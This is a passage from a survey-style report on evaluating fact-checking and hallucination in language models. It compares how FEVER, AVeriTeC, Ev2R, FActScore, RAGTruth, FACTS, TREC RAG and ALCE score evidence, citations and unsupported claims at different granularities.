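| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 81.4 | 85.2 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 13.2 |

All twelve models that Yu and colleagues tested without extra training did best with the crops, but the gain was much smaller for the models that read whole papers well. The trend is uneven, since the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gained slightly more from crops than the 27-billion-parameter one (37.5 points against 34.1). Most of the gain came from narrowing the paper down to the right pages. For GPT-5.2, that step added 16 points, and cropping the pages added fewer than 4.

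Training can also reduce the need for short evidence. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, on about 30,000 automatically generated questions. Its accuracy on whole papers rose from 50.2% to 63.1%, and its gain from crops fell from 27.8 to 22.0 points.

Short evidence helps only if the system picks the right part of the source. In a separate test, the models received the correct pages and drew boxes around the evidence, and Qwen3.5-27B answered from the resulting crops. It scored 77.0% with human-marked crops but at most 52.8% with crops chosen by a model, below the 69.7% it scored with the full pages. A system that cannot locate evidence precisely should therefore pass more text to the model that answers.

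The human-marked crops are an especially favourable kind of short evidence, because experts wrote each question to be answerable from its marked regions alone. Real claims may not be verifiable from a short passage, and in Ghafoor and colleagues' experiment selected passages had no consistent advantage over full studies. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any tested in these experiments. The results so far suggest that they will gain less from short evidence than earlier models did, but confirming this would require testing them on the same claims with marked sentences and with whole documents.

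## Scoring fact-checking systems on their evidence

Most of the experiments on source text gave systems the text and scored only their verdicts. A working fact-checking system also has to find the text, and a benchmark can test this by requiring evidence along with the verdict. FEVER's first baseline scored 50.91% on verdicts alone and 31.87% when evidence was also required, so more than a third of its correct verdicts came without the evidence annotators had marked.

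### Where the baseline lost its points

Thorne and colleagues examined 961 test answers that had a wrong label or wrong evidence. In 28.51%, the label was right but the evidence was inadequate. In 58.27%, the search had found no correct evidence, and in 13.84%, the system had found suitable evidence but misjudged the claim.

In 21.85% of the 961 answers, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. This was expected, since annotators had marked only about 72% of the sentences that experts selected. Some answers that failed only on evidence may therefore have been fully correct, although this group can overlap with the others. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the marked evidence, either because the system had confused two things with similar names or because Wikipedia pages were inconsistent. For example, one page listed Pakistan's economy as 41st in the world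 and another listed it as 42nd.

Thorne and colleagues proposed using the annotations for automatic scoring while people developed their systems, and having people judge the unmarked sentences later.

### The 2018 shared task

A 2018 competition scored systems from 23 teams this way. On a new hidden test set of 19,998 claims, the baseline had a FEVER score of 27.45% and the best system, by Nie and colleagues, scored 64.21%. The table shows some of the results that Thorne and colleagues published. Evidence recall is the share of claims needing evidence for which the system returned a complete set of evidence.

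| System | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (1st) | 42.27% | 70.91% | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| Athene, Darmstadt (3rd) | 23.61% | 85.19% | 65.46% | 61.58% |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.18% | 50.02% | 61.08% | 57.36% |
| Withdrawn entry (18th) | 23.75% | 86.07% | 33.33% | 28.67% |
| Baseline (20th) | 11.28% | 47.87% | 48.84% | 27.45% |
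| Withdrawn entry (22nd) | 26.81% | 12.08% | 57.32% | 22.89% |

The entry with the seventh-best label accuracy finished 22nd because it rarely returned a complete evidence set. The entry in 18th place had the best evidence recall, but its label accuracy was no better than giving every claim the same verdict. A system that answers NEI every time scores 33.33%. Nine of the 24 systems, including the baseline, scored lower, because a wrong guess or missing evidence earns nothing where answering NEI would sometimes have earned a point.

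After the competition, volunteers from the teams and three organisers checked evidence that the systems had returned but the dataset lacked. They drew claims from the 18,846 that at least one system had got wrong, favouring claims that many systems had got wrong and evidence from the better systems. For the first 618 claims, they found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, 280 of them single sentences. They also found 87 NEI claims that should have been labelled Supported or Refuted. These rates are probably higher than in the whole test set, because the sampling favoured claims whose annotations were likely to be faulty. The organisers planned to add the new evidence to the test set but, according to an early version of Thorne and colleagues' report, had no time to use it for the published results, so the 64.21% is based on the original, incomplete annotations.

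### Why sentence matching fails on the open web

Adding missed evidence by hand is feasible when all of it comes from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. On the open web, the same fact may appear on thousands of pages in different words, and two people can check a claim in entirely different ways. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Dr. Fauci advised at a recent press event against wearing masks outdoors. One fact-checker might show that someone else said it, and another might show that the advice itself is wrong. A system could also find a good source published after the annotators finished.

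AVeriTeC stores its evidence as questions and answers. For the claim that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years, the answers give US emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and an estimated rise of 3.4% in 2018. AVeriTeC labels the claim as conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. To test whether the answers were sufficient, a second annotator read them without the original article and gave an independent verdict. If the two verdicts differed, another pair of annotators repeated the process, and AVeriTeC discarded the claim if they also disagreed.

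Later competitions also supplied a collection of web pages for each claim, so that teams did not have to pay for searches. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different searches find complete evidence for 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 claims, searching for questions written by a model found it for 9, and searching for questions written by annotators found it for 16. The full set of queries used to build the collection, which draws on the annotators' questions and answers, found it for 19. The supplied pages therefore make retrieval easier than it would be for a fact-checker starting with only the claim.

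### The first measure: matching words

The first AVeriTeC competition compared a system's question–answer pairs with the annotators' pairs using METEOR, a measure based mainly on the words that two texts share. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, define the evidence score as

score = (1/|Y|) max Σ METEOR(ŷ, y)

Y is the set of reference pairs, and the maximum is over all ways of matching each returned pair ŷ with at most one reference pair y. The method is called Hungarian METEOR because it uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best matching. A verdict counted only if the evidence score was at least 0.25, and the organisers ignored any pairs after a system's first ten. The winning system scored 63% and the baseline 11%.

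Word overlap was a poor measure of whether a system's evidence had the same content as the reference. One system's evidence scored highly because its wording was similar, even though it gave different numbers and contradicted the reference. Repeating questions could also raise scores. When the organisers added two copies of each of the baseline's questions, its evidence score rose by 2 points and its overall score by 0.5, because the copies could match reference pairs that would otherwise have counted as zero.

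The measure also didn't check whether an answer came from the page the system cited. The organisers checked this separately for the four leading systems. They sampled 20 answers from each that an automatic check had failed to confirm. All of the winner's answers were direct extracts. The cited pages supported 19, 17 and 12 of the 20 answers from the other three.

The most serious problem was that Hungarian METEOR scores had a near-zero correlation with human ratings of 278 of the systems' evidence samples, both for coverage of the reference evidence and for relevance to the claim. The two methods still ranked the teams similarly, so Hungarian METEOR worked better for comparing whole systems than for judging a particular answer.

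### How Ev2R works

Akhtar and colleagues designed Ev2R to compare facts instead of words, and to give some credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the returned evidence and the reference evidence into atomic facts, each a separate sentence.
2. The model checks each returned fact against the reference, and each reference fact against the returned evidence, without using outside knowledge. Precision is the share of returned facts that the reference supports. Recall is the share of reference facts that the returned evidence supports. The two are combined into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
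3. A smaller model, trained on fact-checking datasets, reads the claim with the returned evidence and gives a probability for each verdict. The probability of the correct verdict becomes the verdict-based score.
4. The final score is 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × the verdict-based score.

Suppose a system checking the greenhouse claim returns the figures for 2007 and 2017 and two other facts, about coal use and world emissions. If each of the three reference answers counts as one fact, precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and recall is 2/3 = 0.67, so F1 is 0.57. Without the rise in 2018, the evidence appears to support the claim, so suppose the smaller model gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.30. The Ev2R score is then 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.44. The verdict-based part lowers the score because the missing 2018 rise is what makes the claim misleading.

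The next table gives the Spearman correlations between several measures and people's judgments of the 278 samples from the 2024 competition. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the people rank the samples identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The first column covers whether the returned evidence leads to the same verdict as the reference.

| Measure | Same verdict | Coverage of the reference | Relevance to the claim |
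|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | about 0 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| METEOR | 0.152 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| BLEU, another word-matching measure | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o, without reference evidence | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| Ev2R, with GPT-4o | 0.500 | 0.321 | 0.297 |

Ev2R is clearly better at predicting the verdict and moderately better on coverage, but on relevance it is about level with GPT-4o judging without a reference. Much of its advantage on verdicts comes from the smaller model, which reached 0.487 by itself, while recall alone, as judged by GPT-4o, reached 0.314. The advantage also depends on the data. On pairs of evidence sets from FEVER, GPT-4o without a reference was better than Ev2R at predicting whether both sets led to the same verdict (0.457 against 0.366).

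Akhtar and colleagues also altered evidence in several ways, only some of which should change its score. Removing a large part of the evidence lowered Ev2R's recall by 59.5% and the METEOR score by 30.6%. Adding redundant sentences lowered the METEOR score by 26.2% but Ev2R's recall by only 0.1%.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition replaced Hungarian METEOR with Ev2R, but used only its recall, to avoid penalising systems for useful background that the annotators had left out. A verdict now counted only if recall was above 0.5. In the greenhouse example, recall is 0.67, so the evidence would pass even without the fact that decides the verdict, whereas FEVER's rule would have rejected it.

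Systems also had to use models with openly available weights, run on a single graphics processor and take at most a minute per claim. The best of the seven entries, from the CTU AIC team, scored 33.17%, compared with 20.23% for the baseline. In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine text with images. *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers extended Ev2R recall to images. When the text of a piece of evidence matches the reference, a model rates how similar the images are from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match.

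| Competition | Claims | Evidence measure | Cutoff | Baseline | Best system | Correlation with people's coverage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text | Hungarian METEOR | 0.25 | 11% | 63% | 0.005 |
| 2025 | Text | Ev2R recall | 0.5 | 20.23% | 33.17% | 0.404 |
| 2026 | Text and images | Ev2R recall, with image matching | 0.3 | 11.36% | 54.55% | 0.310 |

The scores can't show whether fact-checking improved over these years, because the claims, cutoffs and rules all changed. The HUMANE team came second in 2024 with 57%, second in 2025 with 27.07% and first in 2026 with 54.55%. Its 2024 score may also be inflated, because the pages supplied for some claims included fact-checkers' own articles about those claims, which the organisers later removed.

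The new measure agrees with people much better than the old one, but still imperfectly. In 2025, people rated 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, yet found that 41% of it covered little or none of the reference evidence. Some of that evidence probably checked the claim in a valid way that the annotators had not used. Ev2R's verdict-based score is meant for such cases, but the competition did not use it. In 2026, two people's coverage ratings of the same evidence had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.31 between people and the automatic measure. For evidence from the winning team, HUMANE, the correlation between people and the measure was only 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included the claim's image. The raters often thought the image unnecessary, but the automatic measure could count its absence as a mismatch.

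In all three competitions, systems did worst on claims with rare verdicts. In 2025 no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled not enough evidence or conflicting evidence, and some never predicted these labels. This lowered their overall scores only slightly, since 72% of the test claims were refuted.

Measuring recall alone also rewards systems for returning more text. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared units of evidence on the development data, retrieving ten of each. Ev2R recall was 0.374 for single sentences, 0.413 for blocks of three sentences and 0.522 for whole documents, but a person checking a verdict based on whole documents would have to read ten of them. Recall rose to 0.556 when a model summarised each document and rewrote the summary as an answer to a question, so condensing documents need not lower recall. The 2026 rules limit each piece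 of evidence to 1,500 tokens, which still allows about a thousand words.

### When returning everything counts as a hit

Research on inconsistencies within a single document has the same problem in a simpler form. A model reads a document, decides whether it contradicts itself and lists the sentences responsible. Earlier work scored the list by "evidence hit", which is FEVER's subset condition (the list must contain every annotated sentence) without the five-sentence limit. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that a model could get a perfect hit rate by listing the whole document.

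They kept the hit rate but added two measures. With E as the annotated sentences and Ê as those the model lists,

precision = |E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|

recall = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

Precision falls when a model lists irrelevant sentences, and recall rises with each annotated sentence the model finds. The measures were tested on ContraDoc, whose 449 inconsistent documents each have one annotated sentence, and on a second dataset that merges these documents in pairs, giving each merged document two annotated sentences.

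They compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o. The first asks once for inconsistent sentences. The second, called redact-and-retry, deletes the sentences the model has listed and asks again until it finds no more. The third adds a final step in which the model reviews its list and removes sentences it no longer considers inconsistent. The table gives averages over all inconsistent documents, including those the model did not flag, but the sentence counts cover only flagged documents.

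| Dataset | Method | Sentences listed | Hit rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotated sentence | Ask once | 2.11 | 0.536 | 0.267 | 0.536 |
| One annotated sentence | Redact and retry | 6.40 | 0.634 | 0.203 | 0.634 |
| One annotated sentence | Redact, retry and filter | 2.33 | 0.571 | 0.289 | 0.571 |
| Two annotated sentences | Ask once | 2.04 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.351 |
| Two annotated sentences | Redact and retry | 7.87 | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.576 |
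| Two annotated sentences | Redact, retry and filter | 2.52 | 0.054 | 0.422 | 0.378 |

Redact-and-retry without the filter has the highest hit rate on both datasets, but it lists about three times as many sentences as the other methods. Precision takes these extra sentences into account. The hit rate can also be too strict. On the second dataset, asking once found about a third of the annotated sentences but never both in the same document, so its hit rate was zero.

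The precision figures probably understate how well the model did on the first dataset. The model was prompted to quote the sentences that contradict each other, but the annotations mark only one sentence per document, so a model that correctly quotes both sentences gets a precision of 0.5.

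## Evidence granularity in hallucination measurement

A hallucination rate is the share of generated units that the source does not support, so the same answer can get a different rate when the granularity of either the output or the source changes.

Suppose a model answers a question in four sentences, each making two claims, and cites a passage for every sentence. One of the eight claims has no support in the source document. Two others, in two other sentences, have support in the document but not in the passages cited for them.

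| Unit of output | Unsupported, checked against the whole document | Unsupported, checked against the cited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Claim | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

All six figures are correct. The two further claims are citation errors, and whether they also count as hallucinations depends on the source unit.

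The response-level hallucination rate rises with response length even if a model's reliability stays the same. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a response with k claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This probability is 23% for five claims and 64% for twenty, although the claim-level rate is 5% in both cases. The claim-level rate can also be higher than the sentence-level rate. If one long sentence makes five unsupported claims and three short ones make one supported claim each, the rate is 25% by sentence and 62.5% by claim.

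The output unit can also change which model looks better. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives two error rates for the same traffic. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The response-level rate counts only major errors, so the change of unit may not fully explain the reversal.

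### Single facts against a knowledge source

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a long answer into atomic facts and check each one against a chosen source such as Wikipedia. For an answer y,

f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its responses, taken over the prompts it answers. The metric evaluates individual facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts. In the paper's example, one biography has 66.7% of its facts supported and another has 10.0%, but a yes/no verdict on each whole biography would give both zero.

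Freelancers checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. These scores count irrelevant facts as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and its score would rise to about 85% if irrelevant facts were left out.

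FActScore identifies which facts are wrong but not which passages of the source contradict them, and sometimes no passage does. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had labeled unsupported. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them, but finding 7 others required reading a whole page, often because the page omitted something it would have mentioned if true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Three of the 30 were annotation errors. In one, annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his own page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does.

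The score also does not measure omissions. One biography of Mary I of England has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer about obscure people, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of refusals and the number of facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar automatically estimated scores, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37.

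FActScore assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia but not for contested topics. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps these assumptions and the same procedure of splitting text into facts and checking each one. VeriScore and VeriFastScore also judge single claims, but against web search results.

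### Marked spans in the answer

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the exact words in a response that the supplied text does not support. Six models produced 17,790 responses by answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. The annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans in 7,664 responses, or 43.1% of the total. The share was 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for business descriptions.

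According to one retrieved passage, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model wrote that readers should book between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures." An annotator marked that part of the sentence as a conflict, which locates the error much more precisely than a verdict on the whole response would.

RAGTruth marks hallucinations in the answer, but *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not align the responses with the input text. A person can usually find the conflicting source sentence for an error like the ultrasound one, but most of the hallucinations are details with no basis in the source, so there is no sentence to find. Niu and colleagues also mark details that are missing from the source but may be true, such as the name of a local official,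 and give them an extra tag so that users with a looser standard can exclude them.

RAGTruth's counts show how models change places when only the output unit differs:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination, of 2,965 | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 401 | 533 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 485 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,677 | 3,799 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,832 | 3,302 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,953 | 3,562 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have nearly the same number of responses with a hallucination, but GPT-4 has 9% fewer hallucinated spans. Mistral-7B has the most responses with a hallucination, while Llama-2-13B has the most hallucinated spans, concentrated in fewer responses.

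Smaller units are harder to label. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. SciFact's experts likewise agreed more on verdicts than on rationales. The gap is larger for automatic detectors. A Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 78.7 for detecting whether a response contained a hallucination and 52.7 for locating the hallucinated text, measured by character overlap. GPT-4-turbo, which was not trained on the data, scored 63.4 and 28.3, and annotators had marked only 18.4% of the text it flagged.

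A detector that locates hallucinated spans imprecisely can still be useful. Niu and colleagues used theirs to choose between answers from two weaker models. Choosing at random gave a hallucination in 52.4% of cases, and choosing the answer with fewer detected spans gave 41.1%. When they accepted only answers with no detected spans, the rate fell to 19.3%, but only 328 of the 450 test cases had such an answer. The last rule requires a detector to judge only whole responses.

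Researchers were still using RAGTruth in 2026, but they scored it in different units, so their results are not directly comparable. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* uses the official character-level scores. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores whole answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also counts a whole response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span, which gives hallucination rates on question answering from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

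### Sentences against whole documents

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with *MiniCheck*, pools ten datasets in which people judged claims against documents. Most of the claims are sentences from model outputs, although one dataset uses single facts and WiCE uses sentences from Wikipedia. The benchmark scores verifiers, so it doesn't measure how often text-generating models hallucinate.

Checking an answer sentence by sentence shows which sentences are faulty, but not which part of a sentence is wrong or which part of the document is relevant. Splitting sentences into facts locates the error, but it raised GPT-4's average on the benchmark only from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of checking the whole test set rose from $107 to $212. Splitting is therefore worth paying for if someone needs to correct the sentence, but not if they only need to know whether to trust it.

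Judging sentences one at a time also removes their context. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven of the datasets so that each claim could be understood on its own. This changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's average accuracy stayed at 75.3%, but the researchers still expect such rewriting to matter for retrieval.

If a claim comes with several documents, *MiniCheck* counts it as supported when any one of them supports it. It would count the Rodney King claim as unsupported if the riots page and the county page were separate documents. None of the ten datasets required combining documents, so the benchmark provides little evidence about claims that depend on several documents together.

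### Leaderboards in use in 2026

Some of the most visible leaderboards score whole responses. Vectara has models summarise articles and uses its own detection model to score each summary from 0 to 1, counting anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A summary with one serious invention can therefore raise a model's hallucination rate as much as a summary that is invented throughout. According to dev.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*, the test set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated the results in May 2026. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer Vectara leaderboard that also covers question answering and data-to-text writing. Its judge is a language model guided by human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

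*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) averages scores from four Google tests. One of them, Grounding, checks a long response against a document supplied with the prompt. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the original version of this test, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), had 1,719 examples with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and used a panel of three language models as judges. The current version uses new judges, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

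The other three FACTS tests use different units and sources. Each question in the Parametric test is about one fact, and the model gets no source text. In the Search test, the model can use a search engine. The Multimodal test uses questions about images, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white text inside the mural, when the signature was black text below the mural. To validate this test's automatic judge, people looked for contradictions sentence by sentence, although the judge gives one verdict per response.

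In the launch results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score (68.8%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at staying within a supplied document, with a Grounding score of 74.2% against 69.0%. The Grounding score is therefore a better guide than the average for choosing a model to summarise documents.

Tests with one short answer per question raise a further problem, because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%. As a result, gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate over all questions is less than half its error rate over attempted questions, while o4-mini's two rates are almost the same.

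| Benchmark | Unit of output | Source text | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, OpenFActScore | Single fact | Wikipedia or another chosen source | Share of a model's facts with support |
| RAGTruth | Span of words, or whole response | Text or data supplied with the prompt | Accuracy of hallucination detectors |
| LLM-AggreFact | Mostly sentences | Whole document | Accuracy of verifiers |
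| Vectara's original leaderboard | Whole summary | Whole article | Share of a model's summaries with a hallucination |
| FACTS Grounding | Whole response | Whole document | Share of a model's responses that pass |
| FACTS Parametric, SimpleQA | Answer to one question | None supplied to the model | Share of questions answered correctly |

LLM-AggreFact was also still active late in the year, with the new set of leading models that *GauntletScore* lists for November 2026.

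### Answer sentences and cited passages at TREC

None of the benchmarks in the table checks an answer against the passages it cites. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this in its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human judges with GPT-4o on 45 submissions covering 36 topics. The human judges made 10,907 judgments, each on one answer sentence and one cited passage, which was usually 500 to 1,000 characters long.

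Judges chose between full support, where the passage supports everything in the sentence, partial support, where it supports only some of it, and no support. These count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. The passage cited for the first sentence supports it partially, the passage cited for the second supports it fully, and the third sentence has no citation:

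weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

An uncited sentence therefore lowers recall but not precision. One 2024 submission had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of only 0.445.

TREC submissions could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges looked only at the first so that they could cover more topics. This makes precision and recall identical when every sentence has a citation. Precision is meant to penalise unnecessary citations, but it cannot penalise any after the first. The scores can also understate how well an answer is supported. One sentence about Taylor Swift and John Mayer mentions their age difference, Mayer's reputation and Swift's feeling of having been taken advantage of, and it cites three passages. The human judge and GPT-4o both found partial support in the first passage, which covers the age difference and the reputation.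 The other two passages might have supported the rest, but neither judge considered them. A low TREC score therefore cannot be read as a hallucination rate for the whole answer.

For 22 topics, people judged the pairs from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably comes from people accepting a label they would not have chosen themselves. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with editing, calculated from the published counts.

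When people and GPT-4o disagreed, GPT-4o usually found more support. Judging from scratch, people found that the citation gave no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found this in 18%. The two still ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

An independent human judge reviewed 537 pairs on which the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed, and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the first judge. The kappas were 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the first judge in the topics with edited labels, and 0.29 and −0.03 in the topics judged from scratch. Because all these pairs were disputed, the kappas do not measure how reliable either judge is on ordinary pairs, and they rest on one person's decisions. They do suggest that human labels are a weak gold standard here. The first judges sometimes overlooked statements in the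 middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of the answer sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

Llama 3.1 405B, a second language model, judged the same pairs and agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the first human judges (0.60 versus −0.20 in the from-scratch condition). Agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right, because they may make the same mistakes.

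*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's track, which used longer questions that each cover several sub-questions. NIST's assessors and a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, judged support on 17 of these longer questions, again using only the first citation. On 22 questions, the assessors also measured how many sub-questions the answers covered. The table shows five of the submissions.

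| Submission | Weighted precision, human | Weighted precision, GPT-OSS 120B | Sub-questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 40% |
| auto_plan | 0.45 | 0.68 | 62% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 65% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 70% |

Among the submissions the assessors checked for coverage, the one with the best support covered the fewest sub-questions. Kun-Third had the best coverage but less than half the support score of that submission. Like FActScore, weighted precision gives higher scores to answers that say little. GPT-OSS 120B also graded nearly every submission more leniently than the assessors did, by varying amounts. One submission scored 0.41 from the assessors and 0.68 from GPT-OSS 120B, which moved it ahead of several that the assessors had rated higher.

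### Errors of automatic judges

Raters can give similar average scores and still disagree about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, scored answers from 0 to 2 on how well they were grounded in the retrieved text. People gave an average of 1.632 and GPT-5.4 gave 1.667, but the kappa between them was only 0.40. Such scores may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but they are a weak basis for deciding which answers to withdraw.

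Min and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they automated FActScore. ChatGPT classified single facts more accurately than a method based on a smaller LLaMA model, but most of its errors were unsupported facts labelled as supported, so it estimated InstructGPT's score at 47.6%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. The LLaMA-based method's errors fell in both directions and largely cancelled out, giving 41.1%. They cancelled less well for PerplexityAI, which the same method scored at 61.6% instead of 71.5%.

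*The RAT* (2026) tested language-model judges on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The judges recognised most successes but also accepted many failures, which inflated the success rates. Because of this bias, even large numbers of their labels could not replace a modest number of human ones.

Consider a judge that misses 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones. If the true hallucination rate is h, the judge reports

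0.70h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.65h

If a judge misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, it will report a true hallucination rate of 40% as 31%, 10% as 11.5% and 2% as 6.3%. This makes the gap between the best and worst models look smaller than it is. Researchers can calculate the true rate from the reported one if they know both of the judge's error rates, but estimating those requires a human-labelled sample. The sample has to use the same units as the reported rate, because a judge that misses 30% of errors when checking single claims against a passage may miss a different share when checking whole responses against a long document.

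## Sentence, paragraph and document citations in retrieval-augmented generation

Developers make a language model cite its sources by splitting the source text into numbered units and instructing the model to write the matching numbers after each statement. Software then turns the numbers into links or quotations. The passages that TREC's judges checked were units of this kind. The size of the units limits how precise a citation can be. For example, a model that receives only numbered web pages cannot cite a specific sentence.

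### Passages in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions. A system searches Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages, writes an answer, and cites up to three 100-word passages per sentence. Gao and colleagues chose this length because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page, which Bing Chat cited at the time, and because more short passages fit into a model's input.

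An entailment model scores the citations. Citation recall for a sentence is 1 if its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it, and 0 otherwise. For precision, a passage counts as irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence by itself and the other cited passages together still entail it. If a sentence has a recall of 0, all its citations get a precision of 0.

Suppose an answer contains the Rodney King claim and cites one passage on the riots and one on Los Angeles County. Neither passage supports the claim alone, but both count as relevant because removing either leaves the claim unsupported. Adding a passage about an unrelated film lowers precision to 2/3. The rule works badly if the third passage is instead another one about the riots. Neither riots passage entails the claim alone, and if either were removed, the other two passages would still support the claim, so both riots passages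 count as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/3, although every passage bears on the claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not detect partial support.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% when it read five passages per question. When it instead answered from memory and a search model then attached the closest passage to each sentence, the answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts (38.3% against 40.4%), but the citations supported them much less well, with recall and precision both falling to 26.7%.

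### Passages that suffice only together

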